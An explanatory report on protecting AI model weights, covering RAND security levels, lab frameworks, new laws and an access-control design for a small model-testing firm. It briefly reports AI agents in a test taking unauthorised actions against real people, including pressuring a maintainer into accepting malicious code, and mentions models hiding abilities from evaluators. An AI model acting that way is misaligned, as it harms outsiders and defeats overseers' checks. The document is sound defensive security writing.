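RAND bans shared accounts at its lowest security level. Each user must have an account that only they use, and nobody may share a password under any circumstances. NIST and the payment card industry, by contrast, allow shared logins under certain conditions. Read literally, RAND's ban also covers an emergency account whose key is kept in a safe for any administrator to use. A lab could instead give each administrator a separate emergency account. It could also depart from RAND's recommendations, since RAND intends the levels to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them.

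At SL2, the whole development team can still have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers that have the same protections. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and it calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

At SL3, RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. It suggests three alternatives. Staff can use reviewed programs that return only results, such as the model's answers. They can run any code on a server that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. Anthropic's requirement that a colleague approve access would not meet RAND's rule, because an approved engineer could still copy the file. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is closer to what RAND proposes.

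For the second method, RAND gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. Under that quota, one researcher would need almost 42 years to smuggle out a two-terabyte model compressed to 500 gigabytes. All 50 together could do it in ten months, so a lab that uses quotas also needs a limit on the total for all researchers.

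RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the data-limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A team of fifteen would fit under even the lowest cap, so a small team has to decide which members need access instead of relying on the caps.

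Each higher security level makes it harder to keep work going. SL2 requires qualified security staff to be on call around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of the week with one person at a time takes at least five people working 40 hours each, although RAND accepts an outside team. At SL3, security staff must review every sensitive action before it happens. Copying the full weights also takes approval from several people, including a senior executive, so it is delayed if that executive is unavailable and has no deputy.

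SL5 goes furthest, because it bars any alternative means of access and any system for recovering a lost key. That appears to rule out emergency accounts and backup key shares like ICANN's. RAND would accept the risk of a lab losing access to its own model so that a thief has no alternative way to reach it. That may be reasonable for a model that a hostile state badly wants, but it would make little sense for most other files.

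### The seven urgent measures of 2024

RAND (2024) identified seven measures that labs should adopt first. None was widespread at the time, and RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year. Labs have since disclosed some progress on most of them, but outsiders can seldom tell how much.

Two of the measures were to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Anthropic's highly restricted groups of computers and OpenAI's tighter access rules are steps toward these measures. Neither company has said how many copies exist or how many people can access them.

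RAND's seven recommendations also include making it harder to copy weights through the programs that use them, hiring outsiders to attack the lab's systems, setting up insider-threat programmes, and building several layers of defence. Anthropic limits outgoing data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists limits on the rate of access to unreleased models, penetration tests, staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. Both companies say they have built several layers of defence, but outsiders cannot know whether one failure would defeat several layers at once.

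The seventh measure, confidential computing, seems furthest from completion. It keeps data encrypted until inside a protected part of the processor, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, found gaps in the chips now on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the host computer's main processor for this protection, and the manufacturers don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks.

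### The 2026 list for SL3

RAND's 2024 security levels were guidelines. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, turns the third level into a standardised list of 262 controls adapted from the NIST catalogue. The controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND expects labs to be able to introduce them gradually within six to 12 months.

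Labs that already follow the NIST catalogue could build on their existing accounts, logs and procedures if a standard adapted it. The catalogue also leaves many details open that a standard for one industry could set. For example, FedRAMP's *access control* reproduces a NIST rule about telling the people who manage accounts when someone leaves, moves or no longer needs certain information, but NIST lets each organisation choose the deadline. A month might be fine for access to a staff newsletter, but it would be far too long for access to model weights.

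The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries a Reuters account of the report, which Reuters could not verify. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both companies, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

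If she is right, neither company fully meets SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. This fits with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in it that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against governments using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI replied to the newspaper that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The assessments are not public, so nobody outside can see which controls are missing. "Just below" SL3 could describe a lab that lacks three minor controls or one that lets 500 people copy the weights.

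### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build SL5 data centres with proven technology, as long as the centres only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. SL5 is harder to achieve where new models are developed, because researchers there need far more freedom.

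In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. They worked with engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. They want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It thanks the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among other contributors, though this doesn't mean that either endorses the whole draft.

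Under the draft, a lab would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", sealed groups of computers inside a larger network that is cut off from the internet. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave. This would stop researchers from working as many now do, typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again. If a researcher makes 20 small changes a day and testing and signing takes half an hour each time, the researcher would wait ten hours a day. Those who study a model's inner workings would be most affected, because they need direct access to its weights.

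Two people would have to approve critical operations on protected models. The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. At the lowest level, staff go through basic background checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, vetting includes interviews with the person and their references, and the strictest obligations include restrictions that apply after the person leaves the company.

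Only people at the fifth level could enter the most protected areas, called Red Zones, without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. Entrances would have double doors to stop a second person from slipping in behind the first. These controls would have made Linwei Ding's borrowed badge much less useful. The pairing rule is expensive, though, because keeping two people in a Red Zone at all hours takes at least nine employees with the highest clearance, before allowing for holidays or illness.

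Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough. An employer can check a degree, call a former manager and search court records, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files for a candidate's undisclosed contacts. That matters because, as RAND points out, capable governments sometimes train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and a candidate prepared this way may have excellent references. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

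Government vetting would help, but it has failed badly before. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did enormous damage as a spy inside the FBI. Both worked for organisations with far more power to investigate their staff than any AI lab has, so the two-person rule is worth keeping however good vetting becomes.

### Training methods and compartments

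*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale for model weights to cover training methods and other design know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A thief who gained a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

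Researchers identified 44 ways for such insights to leak. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference.

A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which divide information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. OpenAI's "tents" are a simple example. The first two of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe are largely ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal rules for classifying data and a programme against insider threats. At the highest levels, a lab might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, which many of them would find hard to accept.

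The security levels for weights and insights need not match. A lab could aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting insights more strongly than weights makes less sense, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

Compartments also leave a lab vulnerable when staff are absent. If only three people understand a method, and one resigns while another is on leave, an emergency account cannot replace what they know. The lab can keep a full written description of the method in a restricted store that logs every reader. The description is another copy to protect, but it is easier to guard than a hurried explanation to a successor.

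### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code's security measures include a register of every device and place that holds the weights, multi-factor authentication, and an audit at least every six months of who has access. Signatories must also limit how many people can access the weights except through a hardened program. A lab may replace a measure with another that achieves the same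 aim. The security duty ends once a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take an exceptional amount of computing power to train. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. If they don't follow it, they risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't prescribe specific controls, such as a ban on shared accounts or a requirement for a second person's approval.

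New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The laws differ more in what a lab must report after a theft. Under California's law, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A lab could therefore have a complete copy of a model stolen and have no duty under that provision to tell the state. Signatories of the European code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The European rule is better suited to weights, because the harm from a stolen copy may come long after the theft.

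All three sets of rules apply to developers. A small company that tests models for them usually has no direct duty under these rules but is more likely to face the same requirements through its contracts. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that labs review their suppliers' security. At SL3, it expects suppliers to be about as secure as the lab.

### OpenAI's answer to the laws

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to satisfy both the California law and the European code. The headings in its list of security measures closely match those in the code. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

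OpenAI's framework is much less exact about access. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, such as multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging. Because these controls are only examples, the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to getting a second person's approval each time someone opens the weights.

The section on programs that use the weights is even less strict. OpenAI limits access to authorised staff and reviews its controls regularly, but doesn't say how many people have access or how often it reviews the controls. The section also says that "provisioning of access", which means giving someone permission, "may be monitored and logged". Because of the word "may", OpenAI could grant access without recording who approved it and still comply with its own framework. An investigator might then find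 a log of everything an account did, but no record of why its owner had access.

The framework doesn't mention RAND's levels, and its security section doesn't say which attackers OpenAI expects to stop, although the European code requires signatories to decide this. For European purposes, the document is a public summary of a longer framework, which could explain some of these omissions. OpenAI may also do more than it has published, as its security changes in August suggest.

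California's law also gives companies a reason to be vague. A lab that promises to log every grant of access breaks its framework the first time an administrator forgets, so lawyers will prefer to say the lab "may" log them, which it can't violate. Yet a more exact promise would tell an attacker almost nothing. OpenAI could commit to recording who requested and who approved every grant of access, and to reviewing the full list every three months, without publishing anyone's name.

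### The June 2026 order and users' nationality

In June 2026, the US government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Like the export rules on dangerous biology, the order applied based on a person's nationality, regardless of their location. It gave labs a more immediate reason to know who is behind each account.

An online service can't easily apply such an order only to the users it covers. It usually has a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, which don't reliably show nationality. A Canadian working in Boston looks much like an American, and an American on holiday in Paris looks foreign. When a business uses the model through an API key, the developer may see only the name of the business, which could have thousands of employees and customers. That is probably why Anthropic switched off commercial and public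 access instead.

Shared accounts make the problem worse. Suppose eight people share a login and each has a 10% chance of being a foreign national. The chance that at least one is a foreign national is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For a vendor with 30 evaluators on one login, it is about 96%. The lab would have to shut out the whole group, including everyone the order allows to stay. It also couldn't prove that only permitted people had used the model. With individual accounts, the lab can suspend only the users it needs to, and its log provides evidence that it complied.

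Individual accounts are not enough by themselves, because a username doesn't show a person's citizenship. Under the NIST rules that FedRAMP reproduces, an organisation can base access on attributes it defines, and one of these could be eligibility for a particular model. The lab would check each person's documents once and then store only a yes or no for each model, so it wouldn't hold a large collection of passport scans that could be stolen. It should take legal advice first, because US law limits how far employers can treat staff differently by citizenship when no law or order requires it.

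AI agents have no nationality, so a lab would have to check the nationality of the person each agent works for. An agent without a named owner would be as much of a problem as a shared login.

### Whether long lists reward paperwork

A company can satisfy a list of 262 controls on paper and still be easy to steal from. If each control takes two working days to set up and document, the full list takes 524 days, more than two years of one engineer's time, and some of that will go into writing policies that nobody reads. Managers may care more about passing the next audit than about fixing the weakness an attacker would use. Google's system for catching people whose badge and login were in different places would have satisfied an auditor who checked only that it existed, but it missed Ding.

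RAND accepts part of this criticism. In 2024 it warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs towards a fixed set of requirements. But it also saw a danger in flexible frameworks, because companies left to define security for themselves reach wildly different conclusions about what is enough. That is tolerable only when a mistake harms no one outside the company. A fixed list of requirements also helps companies find blind spots, since excellent protection against hackers doesn't secure a forgotten backup or stop a bribed engineer.

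One alternative is to set a numerical target and let labs choose how to meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for offering only a vague estimate of the resources needed to contain its models, and calls for a definite threshold that its protections must meet. Compliance with a numerical target would be hard to check. If ten labs each had a 1% chance of having their weights stolen each year, there would be about one theft a decade, which is too few to tell whether a lab had met a 1% target or was running a 3% risk.

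*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a regime needs an authority with enough expertise and money, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for those who fail to comply. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps. A long list of requirements with no inspections is therefore likely to work poorly, mainly because nobody checks compliance.

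For the riskiest developers, Mitch and colleagues describe a government-run regime with visits, independent attempts to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. They expect it to provide the most security and cost the industry the most. Voluntary, industry-run certification would be cheaper but probably weaker, since companies could abandon rules they found too strict. Mitch and colleagues also advise matching requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity, which matters to small firms that can't spare an engineer for two years.

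Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Free Press Journal. The case for binding rules is strongest for the basic controls, because RAND found that experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. It is weaker for the upper levels, because some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

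An inspector can test many of the basic controls in an afternoon. They can ask a lab to name the person behind a random log entry, try to log in with a former employee's account, and have an ordinary engineer try to copy a dummy weights file. If the copy succeeds without triggering an alert, the lab's written policy on weights is of little use.

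## A worked design for a team of fifteen that tests AI models

An inspector who made those checks at a small company that tests AI models would probably find a few shared passwords and nobody whose main job is security. Suppose such a company has 15 people. Three labs let it use unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards switched off. It has written 600 private test questions. One lab has also lent it two terabytes of confidential model weights, and it runs the model on rented cloud servers.

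Twelve of the 15 are researchers or engineers. Two of the engineers, Noor and Felix, also administer the cloud servers, and Judith, the operations manager, opens and closes staff accounts. All three have other work, so the controls have to be simple enough to run in about an hour a week.

### How real evaluators control access

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had about 30 staff in August 2025, twice as many as the imaginary company. In a February post about its controls, METR (2026) says that only the researchers testing an unreleased model can generate or read its answers. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a similar idea in an early security policy, under which its internal software would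 show a researcher "model 1" instead of the lab's name. These habits take almost no effort, and a person who doesn't know whose model it is can't let the name slip.

METR's staff log in through one central service that accepts only FIDO2, the standard behind physical security keys. These keys don't work on fake login pages. Most services also block devices that METR hasn't approved. Requests to models go through an internal gateway that checks a token each time. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) says that METR reviews everyone's access every quarter and removes a leaver's access within three days. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. A Type 1 report covers only the design of controls on one date, so it doesn't show whether people follow them afterwards.

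In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's API keys. According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. The web application had been built quickly with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

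METR's gateway didn't help, because the server held the developer's own key, which the attacker could use without going through METR. The audit wouldn't have helped either, because it covered METR's production platform and explicitly left out developers' sandboxes. Nobody noticed the extra usage because METR often runs very large tests and its staff were used to odd error messages. There was no bill to query, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that key.

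In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it by probing its public systems, trying stolen passwords and sending phishing messages to staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool that could have revealed unpublished results, including some private-model results that should never have been in the database. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Its experience suggests that a team of 15 with no security staff should be modest about what it can protect.

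### What the company has to lose

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on consultations with 39 experts and distinguishes three levels of access for outside testers. At AL1, or black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers. At AL2 they can see some of the model's internal workings or retrain it on their own data. At AL3 they can see everything, including the weights.

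Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it. The imaginary company's assets fit their categories roughly as follows.

| What the company has | Closest type of access in RUSI's framework | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Use of three unreleased models | Query and inference | Getting round the model's safeguards |
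| Private test questions and results | Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| A copy of the weights | Model internals (read) | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Rented servers that run the weights | Compute infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its purpose |

Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The table is still a good reason for the company to worry most about the weights and the servers that run them.

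Hurel and colleagues write that stolen credentials and leftover access make every other risk worse, but a small team can do much to prevent both. They recommend security keys, credentials that expire automatically, departure checklists and a search for dormant accounts. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, while evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures. The company can therefore reasonably ask each lab to give every tester a separate credential with an expiry date.

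The company may get three different answers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the standards for access to advanced models as fragmented and ad hoc. Labs may also ask for evidence of the company's own security, and Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring an assessment before access begins. Certification takes time even for established evaluators. In November 2025, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* said it was still working towards a SOC 2 Type II report, which examines whether controls work over a period of months.

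### The case for sharing logins

Some services offer only one login per customer. A lab may issue one API key for the whole company, and a small data supplier may never have needed to offer a second user account. The company has to share these logins and keep its own record of who uses them.

Cost is a weaker reason to share a seat on most tools than on expensive specialised ones. At $40 per user per month, 15 seats cost $7,200 a year and one shared seat costs $480. But if only four people use the tool, four seats cost $1,920, so most of the saving comes from not buying seats for people who don't need them. For a specialised tool at $1,000 per user per month, four seats would cost $48,000 a year and one would cost $12,000. The company could reasonably share one seat on such a tool if the supplier's terms allow it and the tool holds nothing confidential.

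Some tests are urgent. Irregular, a security company that runs hacking tests for leading labs, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. If the only person with access sleeps for eight hours, a 48-hour test loses a sixth of its time, and a colleague will be tempted to borrow the password. The company can avoid this by taking a few minutes before the test starts to add four people to a group, so that each has their own access.

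The shortage of administrators is harder to solve. Noor may be on holiday when Felix is asleep, but appointing six administrators would give very powerful accounts to nearly half of a company of 15. Giving another engineer a separate administrator account provides the same cover and access as sharing Noor's password, and it keeps the record of who did what.

### Seven steps and what they cost

Real evaluators don't appear to publish what their controls cost or how long they took to set up, so the figures below are rough planning assumptions that the company should replace with suppliers' quotes. The steps are listed roughly in order of how much protection each hour of work adds.

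| Step | Hours to set up | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on, with two security keys per person | 20 | $1,500 |
| Individual cloud roles | 16 | None |
| A separate key for each person and project | 24 | $300 |
| Short-lived tokens | 16 | None |
| A password manager for joint logins | 6 | $1,080 |
| Logs that no single administrator can delete | 12 | $600 |
| Two emergency accounts | 8 | $500 |
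| Total | 102 | $3,980 |

On these assumptions, the whole design takes about two and a half weeks of one engineer's time and just under $4,000. The largest purchase is 30 security keys at $50 each. The company should make one exception to the order by creating the emergency accounts before it requires security keys, because a mistake in the new login rules could lock everyone out.

**Single sign-on** can use the login that comes with the company's email and office software. Everyone gets two security keys and keeps one at home, so losing the other doesn't stop them working. Judith keeps a list of services that can't use the central login, since she'll have to close those accounts separately when someone leaves. Systems that hold a lab's material should reject personal laptops, as METR's do.

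**Cloud roles** apply the principle of least privilege. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, defines this as giving users and software only the access they need for their duties. The company creates a group for each lab's model, one for the test questions and one for the weights. Three researchers belong to the weights group, and each needs a colleague's approval to open the files for a few hours. Noor and Felix don't belong to it. As administrators they could add themselves, but that would send an alert to the other two people who receive alerts.

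**Separate keys** are simple if the labs issue them. If four people work on each of the three models, the company needs 12 keys. If a lab issues only one key, Noor can put it in a gateway like METR's, which gives each person a token for each project and sets a daily spending limit. The thief in METR's case used almost $29,000 worth of access a day. With a limit of $2,000 a day, three weeks of unnoticed theft would have come to at most $42,000. The gateway works only if researchers can't get the lab's key, so only Noor and Felix should be able to read it.

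**Short-lived tokens** come from the same gateway. A researcher logs in with a security key each morning and gets a token that lasts 12 hours. An overnight test gets its own token, which expires when the test is due to finish or after 72 hours, whichever comes first. Expiry gives little protection if an intruder controls the machine that receives new tokens. METR's attacker had added their own login key to the researcher's server, so they could have collected each new token.

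**The password manager** holds the joint logins that the company can't avoid; suppose there are eight. Each has an owner, a list of permitted users and a rule that only one person uses it at a time. Researchers open entries under their own names, so the password manager records who used each login, and they post in a chat channel when they start and finish. For a sensitive service, the owner changes the password after each use. The company should assume that anyone who has used a password knows it, because even if the password manager can fill it in without displaying it, a determined user can usually recover it from the browser. If the service accepts security keys, each permitted user can register their own, and the owner can remove one person's key without affecting the others.

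**The logs** go to a separate cloud account, in storage that blocks deletion for a year. METR's audit report gives the same minimum for some of its security logs and says that at least three months of them must be readily available. Judith can read the company's logs but not change them, and Noor and Felix can't enter the account at all. Its top-level login needs both a password that only Judith knows and a security key that the director keeps.

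An administrator could still stop new entries from being sent, so the company sets an alert for that. It also sets alerts for an unapproved attempt to open the weights, a new administrator, a token that reaches its spending limit, and any use of an emergency account. All five alerts go to the phones of Noor, Felix and Judith. The company keeps the list short because people are likely to ignore alerts if they get too many. After the March theft, METR likewise worked to get rid of alerts that were mostly noise.

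**The two emergency accounts** follow the pattern described earlier. Their security keys are in sealed bags in separate safes, one in the office and the other at the director's home.

Running all this takes about 54 hours a year. Judith spends half an hour a week on a summary of the logs, which comes to 26 hours. Quarterly access reviews take 12 hours in total, testing the emergency accounts takes four, and handling arrivals and departures takes perhaps 12.

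### A new hire

Sofia joins on a Monday to test lab B's model. Judith has already checked her references and criminal record, and lab B has agreed to let her work on it. Judith creates one account for her in the central login and gives her two security keys, which Sofia registers in the office. The account gives her access to her email, the calendar and the company's ordinary code, but nothing that belongs to a lab.

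The head of the lab B project then asks for Sofia to join that project's group, and Noor adds her until the contract ends. The log records the request, Noor's change and the end date. Nobody has to tell Sofia a password or change an existing one.

Sofia also needs to learn what not to say. METR gives each new employee individual training with mock questions, and Judith could do the same in an hour. A friend at another lab might ask Sofia whether she has tried a certain unreleased model. If she says no about the models she hasn't seen but declines to comment on the others, her friend can work out which ones she has seen. METR warns its staff about this kind of slip.

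### An urgent night run

At 22:00 on a Thursday, lab A sends a new version of its model and asks for results within 48 hours. Marta, one of the four people in the lab A group, starts the test under her own login. At 03:00 the test stops because it has reached its spending limit.

Marta can restart the test but can't raise the limit. She phones Felix, who approves a higher limit from his own laptop. The log records what Marta asked for, what Felix approved and when. In the morning they raise the normal limit for tests of this size so that the next one won't need his approval during the night.

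If neither Felix nor Noor answers, the test is delayed until morning and may lose five hours. The company should accept this, because a late result doesn't justify opening the safe. The company can ask the lab for more time.

A request at 03:00 to connect the test to the internet deserves more suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Irregular accidentally left internet access open in one of its tests, and models attacked a real company's website that they mistook for part of the exercise. Marta should therefore need a second person's approval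 to open the connection, even at 03:00.

### An administrator falls ill

Felix goes into hospital for three weeks, leaving Noor as the only cloud administrator, so she makes another engineer, Idris, an administrator for 30 days. Judith receives the alert about a new administrator and phones Noor to confirm that the appointment is genuine. Everything Idris does appears in the log under his own name.

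Nobody logs in as Felix or asks him for his password, which would be useless without his security key. On the second night a backup fails because it ran on Felix's personal token, which has expired. Noor moves the backup to a service account and looks for other jobs that depend on one person. The company should have found this dependency at a quarterly review, perhaps by having each administrator stay out of the systems for a week to see what breaks.

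If Noor also became unreachable before appointing Idris, Judith and the director would open the safe together, sign out the key and use an emergency account to appoint him. They wouldn't have to change any passwords, because nobody would have learned one.

### A leaked API key

Suppose a researcher notices that a slide from a public talk shows one of the company's tokens for lab C's model. The token's owner or any administrator can cancel it in the gateway. The owner then logs in again to get a new one, while the other three people on the project keep working. The gateway's log lists every request made with the old token. If the gateway accepts connections only from company laptops, a stranger probably couldn't have used the token at all.

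It would be worse if the slide showed lab C's own key, because that key may work from anywhere. Noor would have to ask the lab to cancel it, so she needs the phone number of someone there who can do this on a Friday evening. She would then put the new key in the gateway, and the researchers wouldn't have to change their programs.

The lab's own records include any requests a stranger made with the lab's key, which the gateway's log can't show. If lab C counted 41,000 requests that week and the gateway sent only 29,000, the other 12,000 came from somewhere else. Judith should make this comparison every month, because it might reveal a theft that nobody has reported.

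If the key leaked from a server, replacing it isn't enough, because the intruder may still be inside. After the March theft, METR withdrew all the researcher's access, copied the server's disk for investigators, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. When the company doesn't know how far an intruder has got, it should stop all access to the labs' models until it finds out. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models during its July incident. Either Noor or Felix can quickly stop access through the gateway, though this interrupts every test in progress.

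The company then owes lab C an explanation. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complains that Irregular's account of its incidents gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs. Two pages would be enough for this leak if they cover when the slide went online, when the company cancelled the key, what the records show and who will check future slides.

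### A departure on bad terms

The director decides to dismiss Viktor, a researcher in the weights group, after a long dispute. METR's three-day limit for removing access may be fine for someone who leaves on good terms, but it is long enough to copy a two-terabyte file 16 times over a one-gigabit link.

Judith and Noor therefore prepare a checklist and start on it as Viktor sits down with the director. They close his central account, end any open sessions, cancel his tokens and lock his laptop remotely. Closing the account may not trigger the other three steps automatically. Linwei Ding deleted files from a laptop that Google hadn't yet locked.

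Viktor could open five of the eight joint logins, so their owners change those passwords that afternoon. Judith asks the labs to close any accounts they gave him directly. She collects his security keys and laptop, and leaves the laptop unchanged until she has checked the logs.

She searches everything his account read or sent out in the past year, not just in the week of the dispute. The log also shows when she made her own changes, so the company can prove when his access ended. If she finds that Viktor copied something, she tells the lab concerned and a lawyer before anyone confronts him.

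Dismissing Noor would be much harder. She could have read the labs' keys in the gateway, so all three labs would have to replace them. She might also have created extra accounts or left a program running that lets her back in, and she knows the combination of the office safe. Felix would have to check her work largely on his own. METR had an outside security company check its findings after the March theft, and the imaginary company should sign an agreement for similar help before it needs it.

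### What fifteen people can't do

The company can't watch its logs around the clock because that would take at least five people. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026), a job advertisement, offers £85,000 to £95,000 at the second of its five pay levels. Five engineers at that level would cost roughly £490,000 to £540,000 a year, including the advertised pension contribution. An outside monitoring service would be cheaper, but its staff wouldn't know whether someone reading the weights at 03:00 was a thief or Marta working to a deadline.

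Even full-time security staff miss incidents. AISI stopped all the affected runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the agents' unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier. Irregular found its incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and an attack on a real company is hard to spot in a log full of test attacks.

A limit on outgoing data gives the company more time to respond to a theft. At 50 megabits a second, a thief who started copying the weights on Friday evening would still be copying them on Monday morning, but could finish on Saturday by compressing them first.

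The company also can't vet its staff in depth. It can check references and criminal records, much as METR does. AISI requires the engineer it is hiring to pass a government security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years, but a private company of 15 can't run that kind of check itself. It also can't realistically stop a determined foreign government, since even the leading labs reportedly don't fully meet RAND's SL3.

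### Holding less

The company can reduce what an intruder would find by deleting transcripts of unreleased models 90 days after it delivers its results, unless the contract or an ongoing investigation requires it to keep them. METR also keeps some sensitive data only briefly. Private results that METR had already deleted couldn't have ended up in the database exposed in May. The company can also give up its access to a lab's model between projects.

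The company should first stop holding the weights. If the lab runs the model on its own servers and the company sends questions to it, an intruder at the company can misuse the model only until someone closes the account. In an early policy, Apollo Research suggested other arrangements for tests that require access to a model's internals. Its staff could work at the lab in a guarded room with no network connection, or the lab could run Apollo's tests itself with some form of outside check.

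Confidential computing may eventually let testers study a model's internal workings without being able to copy it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system that would release only approved kinds of measurement and limit how much data could leave. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has tried something similar with an open model of about 744 billion weights. The test software and the protection together added 33–38% to the computing work, according to Tinfoil (2026), which sells the protected servers used in the trial. At that rate a ten-hour test would take 13 to 14 hours, which is tolerable even on a 48-hour deadline. The chips still have the security gaps described earlier.

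Testing through the lab's systems has drawbacks for the company too. The lab may see the private questions, so the company needs either an agreement that the lab won't keep them or a held-out set that the company uses sparingly. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside testing, argues that most work on access has focused on developers' secrets and overlooked evaluators' secrets. The lab also decides which measurements to allow. Questions and answers alone can't reliably reveal an ability that a model has learned to hide, which is one reason evaluators ask for deeper access.

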